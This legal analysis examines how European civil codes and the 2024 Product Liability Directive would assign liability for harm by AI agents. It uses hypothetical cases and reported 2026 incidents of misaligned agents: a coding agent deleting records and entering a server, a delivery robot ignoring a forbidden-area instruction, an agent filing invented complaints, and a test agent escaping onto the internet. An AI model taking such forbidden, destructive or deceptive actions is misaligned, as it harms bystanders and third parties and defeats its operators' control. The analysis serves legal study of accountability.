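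German law makes an exception to strict liability for keepers whose domestic animals serve their occupation or livelihood, if they prove careful supervision. The owner of a pet dog is therefore strictly liable, while a farmer with a guard dog is liable only for presumed fault. By analogy, a hobbyist would be strictly liable for an AI agent and a company would not, even though the company earns money from the risk and can insure it.

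AI agents also differ from animals in scale. A dog can bite only the people near it, while each copy of an agent can reach systems in many countries, and a single update can change every copy at once. A provider also has much more influence over a model it has trained than a breeder has over a dog. Section 833 puts the whole loss on the keeper, which makes sense if nobody else could have made the animal safer.

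Motor vehicles are a closer match in this respect, because they have manufacturers as well as keepers. Section 7 of the German road traffic act makes the keeper liable if the operation of a motor vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property, even if the driver did everything right. The only exception is force majeure. The victim doesn't have to explain what caused the accident. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving kept this rule and set the maximum liability for deaths and injuries in one accident at €10 million, twice the ordinary amount. Austria's law on road and railway accidents leads to the same result. The University of Graz's *Who is liable for AI failures* explains that the vehicle's owner is liable if an AI system steers a car into someone, but it leaves open who is liable when AI is used for other purposes.

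Vehicle law shows that strict liability can handle misalignment very well, since it makes no difference to the victim whether a sensor failed or the software took a prohibited shortcut. But these statutes cover only the dangers they name, and according to the Expert Group, Austria is the only country whose courts extend such rules to similar dangers by analogy. A German judge who thought an agent was as dangerous as a lorry could not apply strict liability to it until the legislature changed the law. The group also found that strict liability for operating computers or software was largely unknown in Europe, apart from narrow exceptions such as the databases of the Austrian courts.

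### Custody of a thing

Article 1242(1) of the French Civil Code makes people answer for the things in their custody, but for most of the nineteenth century nobody treated this as a separate rule. Delebecque traces how judges changed this in *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, a French university course. Workers hurt by machines found it very hard to prove their employer's fault, and in 1896 the Court of Cassation applied the article to a boiler explosion that had killed a mechanic. By 1930 the court had developed a general presumption that only force majeure or another outside cause could defeat.

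The rule applies to any kind of damage, whether or not the thing was dangerous and whether or not a person was guiding it. The custodian of a motionless thing is liable only if its position or condition was abnormal, so a shopper who tripped over a low white-painted wall in a supermarket car park recovered nothing. If a moving thing hits someone, judges presume that it caused the damage. The custodian pays less if the victim was careless.

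The custodian is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. The Court of Cassation adopted this test in 1941, when it held that the owner of a stolen car was no longer its custodian when the thief ran someone over. A deployer could rely on that judgment if an attacker had taken control of its agent. But the judgment wouldn't help the deployer of a misaligned agent, because nobody else has taken control of it. A driver whose car skids on ice remains the car's custodian, and a deployer whose agent ignored an instruction would likewise remain the agent's custodian.

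Owners often remain custodians of a thing while someone else is using it, if they could still have controlled its use. Delebecque reports a 2020 case in which an eleven-year-old used a gun without its owners' permission. The owners remained its custodians because the child had no real power of direction over the gun and they could have locked it away. Courts might take a similar view of firms that leave a powerful agent open to instructions from strangers.

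Choosing between the deployer and the provider is harder. The software firm in the server case set the task and could have stopped the agent, but the agent ran on a model that another company had trained and could update or withdraw. French law normally recognises one custodian at a time, with exceptions such as children who started a fire while smoking together. A company that hires out a car with a driver remains the car's custodian, even though the customer chooses the destination. A hosted agent is somewhat similar, because the deployer sets the task and the provider's model determines how it is carried out.

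Some French legal writers would divide custody of a thing in two. The user would have custody of its behaviour, meaning how someone handles it, and the manufacturer would have custody of its structure, meaning its internal make-up. The Court of Cassation accepted the distinction in 1975 for a bottle of fizzy water but refused in 2003 to apply it to cigarettes.

The distinction is fairly clear for a bottle. If it explodes on the shelf, the cause is its structure, and if someone drops it on a foot, the cause is its use. The distinction is harder to apply to an agent, whose behaviour comes largely from its structure but also depends on its circumstances. The coding agent deleted the records because of tendencies it acquired in training, but also because of the task, the tools and the shortage of storage. A judge who used the distinction would probably make the provider custodian of any misaligned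 tendency, if the EU's limits on national claims against manufacturers allowed it. The victim would then need an expert to determine whether the cause was structure or use, which would bring back much of the difficulty that strict liability was meant to remove.

Article 2051 of Italy's civil code similarly makes people liable for damage caused by things in their custody unless they prove a fortuitous event, which includes an unforeseeable act by the victim or a third party.

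The Dutch rule, article 6:173 of the civil code, is narrower. It covers a movable thing that falls short of the standard one may expect, if people know that such a thing is then especially dangerous to persons or property. The possessor, or the business that uses the thing, is liable if that danger materialises. Not knowing about the defect is no excuse, because the court asks whether the possessor would have been liable under ordinary fault rules had it known of the danger when it arose. This test would defeat a deployer's argument that nobody could have known about the agent's tendency. In most cases, however, the victim must claim against the manufacturer instead if the defect existed when the product came onto the market.

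### Whether software is a thing

A delivery robot is a thing, and its steering software is part of it. It is much less certain whether a program that only sends messages and changes files is a thing, and the codes differ on this. Under the German code and Article 3:2 of the Dutch code, only physical objects are things. Belgium's new Book 6 makes the custodian liable only for a defective physical thing. Under the Czech code, a thing is anything that is not a person and serves human needs, and section 496 expressly includes intangible things.

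The French code does not say whether a "thing" must be physical. A 2017 government draft would have added the word "corporelles" (physical) to the rule on things, which suggests that its drafters did not think the present text clearly excluded intangible ones. But the draft never became law, and French judges have so far developed the rule in cases about boilers, cars, windows and staircases.

The argument for including software is that all the elements of custody are present, because someone uses the agent, directs it and can turn it off. The loss is also as real as if a machine had caused it. It would be strange if the wholesaler's claim depended on whether an agent or a falling cabinet destroyed its records.

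However, the French rule requires neither danger nor a defect, and it has no list of protected interests. If every program were a thing, a shop whose ranking fell after a search engine changed its software might sue without alleging that anything was wrong with the software. Judges would need new limits. Perhaps they would require proof that the program acted abnormally, by analogy with the rule for things that do not move. That condition would cover a misaligned agent but not an accurate ranking. The limit seems workable, but no legislature has enacted it, and a judge might prefer to exclude software from the rule.

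A claimant could also argue that the relevant thing is the computer on which the agent runs. German lawyers use a similar argument when they treat deleted data as damage to a disk. But the computer's custodian is often a cloud company that chose neither the agent nor the task, so the liability claim would be against the wrong defendant.

### Dangerous activities and businesses

Several codes base liability on the activity instead of the object, which avoids the dispute over what counts as a thing. Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Italy, Latvia, Slovakia and Slovenia all have some general rule on dangerous activities or things, according to the Expert Group, but their courts interpret these rules quite differently.

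Under section 6:535 of the Hungarian code, anyone who pursues a dangerous activity is liable for the damage it causes. In *Liability for Intelligent Robots from the Viewpoint of the Strict Liability Rule*, Pusztahelyi (2019) thinks this rule is flexible enough to cover AI. The code does not list dangerous activities, so judges consider the features of the device and the possible consequences. They also ask whether a slight abnormality in normal use could cause disproportionately large or widespread harm. Over time, they have accepted lower levels of danger as enough for the rule to apply.

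A slight abnormality in an agent with permission to delete data can have large consequences. But Hungarian judges define danger as the possibility of significant material harm, and Pusztahelyi considers the rule imperfect where the risk is immaterial or could lead to purely financial loss. In her view, the rule would need to be extended to cover, for example, an agent that concludes bad contracts by automated message.

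Under section 6:535, defendants escape liability only by proving that the cause was unavoidable and lay outside the dangerous activity. Pusztahelyi places software failures, network failures and an AI system's bad choices inside the activity, so a Hungarian deployer could not defend itself by arguing that its agent had pursued a goal nobody gave it.

The person on whose behalf the activity takes place is liable, and this is usually the user. Pusztahelyi doubts that this will remain appropriate when the user does little more than press a button, and suggests that a manufacturer who has the real control could count as the operator. The law normally recognises a single operator for each activity, and the parties can't transfer the role by contract to someone who lacks the means to take control. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, also favours EU rules that make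 a single operator responsible, though only for high-risk systems.

When an accident involves two dangerous activities, fault matters again between their operators. In Hungary, liability falls first on the operator whose side was at fault. Pusztahelyi notes that an autonomous car cannot be at fault, so a human driver who runs into the back of one after it brakes abruptly may bear the whole loss, which she considers inappropriate. A business with human staff could be at a similar disadvantage against a business that uses AI agents.

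Article 2050 of the Italian code covers activities that are dangerous by their nature or because of the means used. To escape liability, the defendant has to prove that it took all suitable measures to avoid the damage. This standard is stricter than ordinary care, and Italian judges seldom find that a defendant has met it. Italy's data protection code provides a precedent for software, since from 2004 until 2018 it applied article 2050 to damage from the processing of personal data. Data processing poses no physical danger, so the precedent shows that the rule can work for immaterial harm. But it took express legislation to apply the rule this way, and a deployer would argue that judges should not do so on their own.

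Poland's code retains an older idea of danger in Article 435, which covers businesses set in motion by natural forces, such as steam, gas, electricity and liquid fuels. Because almost every business now uses electricity, Polish judges ask whether natural forces drive the business as a whole. A railway or a factory qualifies, but an office full of computers does not. A data centre uses enormous amounts of electricity, but it would be odd to make liability for an agent's conduct depend on electricity use.

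Under section 2924 of the Czech code, anyone who runs an enterprise or other facility for profit must compensate for damage arising from its operation, whether the activity itself or something used in it caused the damage. The activity need not involve a thing or be dangerous. The operator avoids liability by proving that it took all reasonable care. The section applies directly, rather than by analogy, to a software firm that runs an agent for a paying client.

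The next section, 2925, imposes stricter liability on particularly hazardous operations, meaning those where one cannot reasonably rule out serious damage in advance "even by exercising due care". Anyone who argues that misalignment is unforeseeable and that no precaution can rule it out comes close to admitting that running the agent meets this definition. The deployer of a kettle-selling agent could still reply that the damage was not serious enough.

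The following table sets out the main rules. "Pure software" means an agent that controls no vehicle or other machine.

| Country | Rule | Who is liable | What frees them | Does pure software fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Section 831, helpers | Principal | Proof of careful selection and supervision, or that care would not have helped | No, the helper must be a person |
| Germany | Section 833, animals | Keeper | For working animals, proof of careful supervision, or that care would not have helped | No |
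| Germany | Section 7 of the road traffic act | Keeper of the vehicle | Force majeure | No |
| France | Article 1242(5), helpers | Principal | Act outside the job, unauthorised and for an unrelated purpose | No, the helper must be a person |
| France | Article 1242(1), things | Custodian | Force majeure | Unsettled |
| Italy | Article 2049, helpers | Principal | Act unconnected with the assigned tasks | No, the helper must be a person |
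| Italy | Article 2050, dangerous activities | Whoever carries on the activity | Proof of all suitable measures | Possibly, if the judge finds the activity dangerous |
| Italy | Article 2051, things | Custodian | Fortuitous event | Doubtful |
| Netherlands | Article 6:173, defective movable things | Possessor or business user | No liability even with knowledge of the danger; usually also a defect that makes the manufacturer liable | No, the thing must be physical |
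| Poland | Article 435, businesses driven by natural forces | Whoever runs the business on their own account | Force majeure, or the sole fault of the victim or an outsider | Unlikely |
| Czech Republic | Section 2924, operation of a business | Operator of the business | Proof of all reasonable care | Probably |
| Hungary | Section 6:535, dangerous activities | Person on whose behalf the activity takes place | Unavoidable cause outside the activity | Possibly, but hardly for purely financial loss |

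### The three cases under these rules

A deployer cannot choose among these rules because, as the European Commission explains, the applicable law is normally that of the country where the damage occurs. A courier company can tell which law that would be because it knows where its robots are, but the software firm in the server case learned which country's law applied only when it found out whose server its agent had entered.

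If the wholesaler is in Germany, it has to prove fault, because the agent is not a person, an animal or a vehicle and so none of the special rules applies. In France, the claim depends on whether software counts as a thing. If it does, the software firm is the most likely custodian and owes the €150,000 even if it took every precaution, less a share for the wholesaler's carelessness with its login details. That carelessness is unlikely to count as force majeure, because people often publish passwords by mistake.

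The wholesaler's claim would be strongest under Czech law. The firm would have to prove that it had taken all reasonable care, which would be difficult after leaving the agent unattended for a weekend with open internet access. If the firm had confined the agent properly, it would probably win. In Italy, the wholesaler would first have to persuade the judge that running such an agent is a dangerous activity. Under Polish or Dutch law, the wholesaler would probably have only a fault claim.

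In the robot case, French law is clearly the most favourable to the passer-by. The robot is a moving thing that struck her, and the courier company used, directed and controlled it. The instruction to stay off the forecourt does not help the company, and neither would a working geofence, because custody does not depend on how careful the company was. A court might also treat the robot as a motor vehicle under the French traffic accident law of 1985. The company could not then rely on force majeure against her, and her own ordinary carelessness would not reduce her compensation.

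If a delivery robot breaks a woman's hip in Germany, her claim may depend on the robot's top speed. The robot is probably a motor vehicle in the technical sense, but section 8 of the road traffic act exempts vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h from strict liability. Since 2021 the exemption has not applied to vehicles that are driving themselves with an "autonomous driving function", a term that the act defines in detail with cars and shuttle buses in mind. If the robot is that slow and does not meet the definition, she has to prove the company's fault, whereas the keeper of a car that hit her at the same speed would be strictly liable.

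The Expert Group considered such robots suitable for strict liability, at least where they might hit outsiders. Hungarian judges already treat motor-driven machines as dangerous, and a Polish judge could probably apply article 435 to a courier business that depends on powered vehicles. In the Netherlands, the company might avoid liability if the robot already tended to fail to follow instructions when the manufacturer sold it. The passer-by would then have to sue the manufacturer.

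The false report case fits these rules worst. The competitor has suffered no physical harm, and strict liability, as Wendehorst observes, is almost entirely restricted to physical risks. German law on animals and vehicles covers only injury and damage to things. The Hungarian rule offers weak protection against purely financial loss. The Czech rule on businesses does not list protected interests, but a judge might hesitate to apply it to a competitor's lost sales. In France, the competitor could try article 1242(1), but it already has a good fault claim and so has little reason to argue about whether software is a thing.

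The competitor would gain most if the helper rules were extended to AI agents. An employee who filed a dozen invented complaints would have committed a wrong in all these countries, and in France and Italy the employer would have to pay the €80,000 however well it had supervised the employee. A German employer could still try to avoid liability by proving that it had chosen and supervised the employee carefully, but this would be difficult for a seller that let its agent write to the marketplace without reading the messages.

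## Product liability under the 2024 Directive

Most of the civil code rules on helpers, animals and things apply to the deployer. In Germany, the passer-by in the robot case could recover nothing under them if the courier company was careful. She can also sue the robot's manufacturer, whose liability does not depend on fault. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*, point out that the EU has no general civil liability regime specific to AI. The closest is the 2024 Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Its articles do not mention AI, but it covers software and so applies to AI agents.

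### What counts as a product

Article 4(1) defines a product as any movable and expressly includes electricity, raw materials and software. The 1985 directive mentioned only movables and electricity, so lawyers argued for decades over whether it covered software supplied without a disk. The new definition settles that question for new products. The German government's bill to transpose the directive into national law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), covers software however a firm supplies it, and its explanatory text mentions AI systems. A coding agent that customers use only through a browser is therefore a product, just as a delivery robot is.

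The Directive still excludes some digital goods. BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, lists media files, e-books and pure source code. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours rather than two to five minutes. A chatbot's bad advice is fairly similar to that column's advice. An agent's act is different because it can cause damage without anyone reading and following advice.

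It is less clear how to classify a file of model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. The file does nothing without a program to run it, but it largely determines how the agent behaves. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the German bill, an agent builder that puts such software into a commercial product is liable for it, but the software's author is not.

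### Who can sue, and for which losses

Only natural persons can claim under Article 5, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim. Article 6 limits the claim to three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used exclusively for professional purposes;
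- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

The manufacturer must also compensate for financial losses that result from such damage, including lost earnings after an injury. Whether victims receive compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Germany is abolishing its €500 deductible for property damage and its €85 million cap on liability for personal injury, according to *Germany* (2026), a summary of the bill by the law firm A&O Shearman.

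The wholesaler in the server case has no claim under the directive. If it is a company, it cannot claim because only natural persons can. A sole trader could not claim either, because the directive does not cover the deletion of business data, such as the order records, or the profit lost as a result. If the agent had deleted a family's holiday photographs from the same server, the family could claim the cost of restoring them, even though the wholesaler's loss is far larger and at least as easy to prove.

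Data used for both private and business purposes are probably excluded too. The exception for property applies only to things used "exclusively" for professional purposes, so damage to a laptop used for both work and games is still covered, but the rule on data does not include the word "exclusively".

The directive also leaves out harm from copying data, because it covers data only when they are destroyed or corrupted. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents obtained private data. A person whose data an agent has read or published would have to rely on data protection law, which the directive does not affect.

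The competitor in the false report case cannot claim under the directive because its €80,000 loss is purely economic. People who let an agent handle their money face the same gap. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October 2026 that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details, and notes that the directive does not cover lost money. If an agent defames someone, that person could claim for resulting depression diagnosed by a doctor, but not for lost customers.

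These exclusions are hard to defend for AI agents. The EU designed product liability mainly to protect consumers, and businesses can often insure their property or negotiate with their suppliers, but the wholesaler had no contract with anyone involved and no reason to negotiate one. The better argument for the exclusions is that one faulty update could cause financial loss to millions of people at once, and a manufacturer could neither estimate nor insure that liability. This is a reason to limit claims for financial loss, perhaps with a cap, but a much weaker reason to exclude claims for a stranger's deleted business records.

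### Who counts as a manufacturer

The passer-by's broken hip is a kind of damage that Article 6 covers. The obvious defendant is the robots' manufacturer. The provider of the underlying model may also be liable, because Article 8 extends liability to the maker of a defective component that made the whole product defective. A component can be intangible, and can be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. A&O Shearman repeats the German bill's example of a navigation service that suddenly fails and causes an autonomous vehicle to crash. A model that a robot uses over the internet to plan its route is much like that navigation service.

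A firm that puts its own name on someone else's agent also counts as the manufacturer. So does a firm that develops a product for its own use, under Article 4(10)(c). This could affect many deployers, because a firm can easily assemble an agent from a rented model and some scaffolding. If the courier company had built its own route-planning agent, it would be liable as a manufacturer even though it had never sold an agent.

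A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting it into service. If product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. Writing instructions for an agent or giving it access to a mailbox is ordinary use. Retraining a customer service model to control machinery would probably be a substantial modification. But if the model provider sells retraining as a service, it has presumably consented to the change, so the change remains within its control.

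When a model provider is outside the EU, as many are, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the Union. If neither exists, the victim can sue a fulfilment service provider, which is a firm that offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. No such firm handles a model that European customers use over the internet, and there may be no importer either. But the AI Act requires most non-European providers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative, and the directive's definition of the term covers anyone in the Union with a manufacturer's written mandate to carry out specified tasks. On a literal reading, a representative appointed to deal with regulators would also be liable to the victim.

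### One misaligned act, or an unsafe system

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court looks at what the public at large may expect, so the passer-by does not need to have known anything about delivery robots. It must consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the manufacturer presented the product and what its instructions contained;
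- the product's reasonably foreseeable use;
- the effect of any ability to keep learning or to acquire new features after release;
- the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it;
- any recall or other safety measure.

This does not settle whether one misaligned act proves a defect. A single exploding bottle is enough to show that this bottle was defective, even if the others are safe. But every copy of an agent runs on the same model, so if one robot tends to take forbidden shortcuts when it is late, all of them do. Any defect is therefore in the design, and courts do not expect a design to prevent every accident.

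Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2009, when side airbags inflated as a car drove over potholes and injured the driver. To decide whether the airbag system was defective, the court asked whether a safer design was technically possible and reasonable when the manufacturer sold the car, and considered the risks and benefits of the alternatives. The unnecessary inflation alone was not sufficient proof of a defect.

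On this approach, the passer-by's best argument is that the manufacturer could have added a geofence that the route-planning agent could not override. Such a geofence is cheap and would not have made the robot much less useful. This argument resembles one about negligence, and she can make it without explaining why the model did not follow its instructions. If the robot had a geofence and the courier company switched it off, she has to argue that the manufacturer should not have allowed the company to do so.

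If no simple safeguard was available, the court needs another benchmark and could compare the robot with a human courier. Suppose that robots injure two people per million deliveries and human couriers injure five. Comparing these rates would suggest that the robot is not defective. However, no careful courier would ride through a crowded forecourt after being told to keep out, so the robot is defective if the court compares this one act with what a careful courier would have done.

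A strict human benchmark might keep safer products off the market. A manufacturer would have to pay for every mistake a person would not have made, with no credit for the accidents its robots prevented that people would have caused. This objection is stronger for a robot that brakes a little late in poor light than for an agent that crosses an explicit boundary to save time, because crossing the boundary is not necessary to gain some other safety benefit.

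The court could instead compare the robot with other delivery robots. This is easier for experts and fairer to a manufacturer that uses the best available methods. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, which keeps the comparison from becoming too strict. However, like the Expert Group's proposal for helpers, the comparison would excuse any tendency that all the leading models share. Article 7 refers to the safety that people are entitled to expect, which may be more than they actually expect. A manufacturer might therefore fail if it argued that after the incidents of 2026 nobody can reasonably expect agents to stay within their permissions, since it would be strange for publicity about a danger to deprive bystanders of protection from it.

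The directive's preamble helps the victim. It links the provision on learning to a legitimate expectation that manufacturers design software to prevent hazardous behaviour, and states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Judges may use the preamble as guidance but are not bound by it, and the passage concerns products that learn after release. Many agents do not, because their tendencies come from training that ended before the sale. Still, it would make little sense to treat a tendency acquired before release more leniently than one acquired afterwards.

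On the most workable reading, the court probably judges the product rather than the single act, though the act can be strong evidence about the product. If an agent breaks an explicit restriction in ordinary use, the court should find a defect unless the manufacturer can explain why people must accept this risk. For misjudgements within the agent's permitted task, such as braking late, comparative accident rates are more informative. No court has yet decided between these approaches.

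Evidence about other copies would help in either case. In 2015, in a dispute over pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the Court of Justice held that if a group of devices has a potential defect, each device in the group can count as defective without proof that it was itself faulty. The court stressed the patients' vulnerability, so the judgment may not extend to delivery robots. But its reasoning suits software, because copies of a program are even more alike than pacemakers.

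### Disclosure and presumptions

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The passer-by could ask for the manufacturer's test results, to learn how often the robots crossed restricted areas in testing, as well as the robot's logs and the manufacturer's reports of similar incidents. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the log runs to thousands of pages.

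Disclosure of evidence is a large improvement on the fault claim, where continental courts offer much less help. But it only works against a defendant the claimant has already sued, and only for evidence that defendant has. If the model provider keeps the records of the model's reasoning, suing only the robots' manufacturer may not be enough to obtain them. Disclosure also doesn't help someone who does not know which agent caused the damage.

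A&O Shearman reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, wanted an express ban on fishing expeditions, which are broad requests made in the hope of finding something useful. The federal government rejected the Bundesrat's amendments as unnecessary or legally risky. The government does not seem to expect many disclosure orders, since it estimates in its bill that they will cost businesses about €26,000 a year nationwide.

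The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 contains several presumptions in her favour. The defendant can rebut all of them.

| Condition | What the court presumes | Value to the passer-by |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant does not disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | High if the manufacturer withholds its logs, none if it produces them |
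| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Depends mainly on the rules for machinery, because the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect | Disputed when the agent was misaligned |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | Causal link | High once she has established the defect |
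| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Useful for technical facts, less so for the standard of safety |

The presumption about obvious malfunctions would help her most, because she would not have to explain anything about the agent. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. She could argue that a robot's job is to deliver parcels without running people over, so one that enters a forbidden area and knocks someone down has obviously malfunctioned. The manufacturer would reply that the sensors, brakes and planning software all worked to specification. Engineers would probably agree and call this misalignment rather than malfunction.

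A judge does not have to adopt the engineers' vocabulary, because the directive does not define "malfunction" and the distinction makes no difference to a bystander. The requirement that the malfunction be "obvious" is a bigger obstacle to the presumption. Here the written instruction to stay off the forecourt makes the failure fairly easy to see. But if an agent had to choose among several permitted routes and took a risky one, only an expert could tell that anything had gone wrong, and the presumption should not apply.

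The last presumption in the table seems written for AI, and A&O Shearman mentions AI systems as a likely use. It could spare the passer-by from explaining why the model did not follow its instruction. But if a complete log establishes what happened, the parties can disagree only about whether the public has to tolerate it. That is a question about the legal standard, so technical complexity does not justify presuming the answer.

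### Liability after the sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. For example, a car maker is not liable for a brake that wore out after years of neglect. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update, a related service or a substantial modification, provided that the cause is within the manufacturer's control.

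The Directive defines control broadly enough to cover any manufacturer that can supply updates, itself or through a third party. A provider that hosts its own model is in control for as long as it offers the service, because it can change or withdraw the model at any time. The robots' manufacturer is in a similar position if the robots download new software.

Control also moves the date at which the court assesses safety. Article 7 refers to the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control, and a hosted agent is still under that control when the accident happens. The manufacturer therefore cannot rely on the lower expectations that applied at launch. If other firms' agents start breaking into servers or ignoring boundaries, it has to check whether its own does the same and release a fix if so. Ordinary fault liability provides this useful incentive only if the victim can prove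 what the firm knew or should have known.

A recall or safety fix is one of the circumstances a court considers under Article 7, so a manufacturer that corrects its model after an accident gives the victim some evidence. But doing nothing is riskier, since the lack of a necessary safety update can itself make the manufacturer liable for the next accident.

According to A&O Shearman, victims who fail to install a safety update may receive less compensation. This does not affect the passer-by, who had no robot to update. If the courier company ignored the update, Article 13 prevents the manufacturer from reducing her compensation for that reason. In most member states, the manufacturer can still avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge.

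### Harm before release

In several of the 2026 incidents, the agent that caused the harm was being tested. Article 11(1)(a) exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing on the market means the first supply of a product in the Union for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity. An internal test involves no supply, so someone harmed by an unreleased model would have to show that the developer put it into service, which Article 4(9) defines as its first use "in the Union in the course of a commercial activity".

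Suppose a developer in Paris tests an unreleased agent, and the agent escapes onto the internet and destroys a student's thesis. The developer made the agent for its own use and ran it as part of its business, so the definition arguably fits. The developer would object that firms test products before putting them into service. If every trial run counted as putting a product into service, the phrase would hardly limit anything.

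The closest precedent supports the student a little. In a 2001 Court of Justice case, one Danish hospital's pharmacy had made a defective fluid that another hospital used to flush a donor kidney, making the kidney useless. The same county authority ran both hospitals and had never sold the fluid, but the court held that the authority had put it into circulation by using it in a medical service. However, the second hospital had used the fluid for its intended purpose, while an agent under test is not yet doing the job its maker intends, even if it can do the same damage.

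The student's claim is weaker if the developer runs the test in California, because the first use then seems to be outside the Union, even though the damage occurs inside it. She could argue that an agent is in use wherever it acts, including on her computer. A court might accept this for an agent that deliberately entered a European system, but "first use" more naturally refers to where the developer runs the agent.

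The more sensible test for the defence is whether the agent was on the market or in service when it did the damage. Read literally, the defence is also unavailable to a developer that first sells the agent a month after the accident, because by the time of the trial it has placed the product on the market. Liability would then depend on a commercial decision that had nothing to do with the harm. Developers also test models that they already sell, sometimes with the safeguards off. The student would argue that the tested model is the same product, and the developer would argue that customers never received that version.

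Most of the known victims were companies, which cannot claim under the directive, so these problems would not arise for them. The directive's weakness here is still serious, because developers deliberately test new models for dangerous abilities. Someone harmed by such a test usually has a better claim for careless containment, or under a national rule that makes whoever runs a dangerous activity liable.

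### How much national law may add

Article 3 forbids national rules that are more or less protective of victims than the directive, unless the directive itself allows them. Lawyers call this full harmonisation. The Court of Justice had read the 1985 directive in the same way. In a 2002 Spanish case, it held that a patient who had caught hepatitis C from a blood transfusion could not rely on an older consumer statute that was more generous to victims, because both liability regimes had the same basis.

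Article 2(4) preserves claims in contract, claims under special liability systems that existed on 30 July 1985, and non-contractual claims based on something other than the product's defect, mainly fault. The German case law under which manufacturers must disprove their fault therefore still applies, and a business whose server an agent has damaged can still claim under section 823. A French claim against a model provider as custodian of the model's internal structure is more doubtful, because it would make a manufacturer strictly liable for the way its product is made, which is very close to liability for a defect.

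National strict liability for deployers has better prospects because of a French hospital case. In 2000, a mattress with a faulty temperature control burned 13-year-old Thomas Dutrueux during an operation at the public hospital in Besançon. French administrative courts make public hospitals pay for harm from defective equipment even if the hospital was not at fault. The hospital argued that EU law allowed strict liability only for the manufacturer.

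In its Dutrueux judgment of December 2011 (C-495/10), the Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not cover a service provider that used defective equipment made by someone else. France could therefore keep its rule, but only if the victim or the service provider could still hold the manufacturer liable under the directive.

The judgment was based on the fact that the hospital used the mattress but did not belong to the chain of production and supply. A delivery company that uses a robot is also outside that chain, so the same reasoning applies, even though the patient was receiving the hospital's service and the passer-by is a stranger. National legislatures can therefore probably make deployers strictly liable to strangers as well, and the French rule on things and the German rule on vehicles can continue to apply to deployers.

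The reasoning does not extend to sellers. In 2006, in a case about eggs with salmonella, the same court rejected a Danish rule that made a supplier strictly liable for a producer's defective product. The reasoning may also fit less well where deployers build their own agents. The new directive treats such a deployer as a manufacturer, so a national rule that made it strictly liable because its agent was defective would conflict with Article 3. A rule that made it liable simply for running the agent would be less likely to conflict, because it would not depend on a defect.

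National law can also fill part of the gap for businesses. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled on a generator that had caught fire in a Lyon hospital. It allowed France to extend product liability to property in professional use, because the 1985 directive did not harmonise that kind of damage. The new directive aims to protect "consumers and other natural persons", so the same reasoning probably applies. The wholesaler could therefore have a product liability claim in France if French legislators keep the extension and a judge accepts that its order records are property. It would have no such claim under the German bill, whose first section limits claims to natural persons.

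### Which agents fall under the new rules

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive continued to apply only to products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction published in May, changed the date to 8 December.

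Which directive applies depends on when the product reached the market, not on when the accident happened. If the courier company's robots reached the market in October 2026 and one of them hits the passer-by in 2028, the 1985 directive still governs her claim. She can recover for her injury, since the robot is a movable thing under both directives, but she cannot rely on the new rules on disclosure, presumptions and updates. If the claim concerned a coding agent with no physical form, the parties could again dispute whether software is a product. Because claims expire after ten years, or later for some injuries that take time to appear, courts could be applying both directives well into the 2030s.

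A provider that replaces the model behind its AI agent every few months will probably not remain under the old rules for long. A small correction does not make an old agent a new product, but a new model with different abilities might, especially if the provider sells it under a new name. A court could also treat a substantial modification as a fresh start, as Article 17 does for the ten-year period. A&O Shearman thinks that even an AI system's continuous learning may count as a substantial modification and restart the ten-year period.

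Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive. Several are late, but Germany is ready. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the Bundestag passed the government's bill, BT-Drs. 21/4297, in October and that the rules apply from 9 December. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky (2026) found in *Neue Produkthaftung* that parliament still had no government bill on 4 December.

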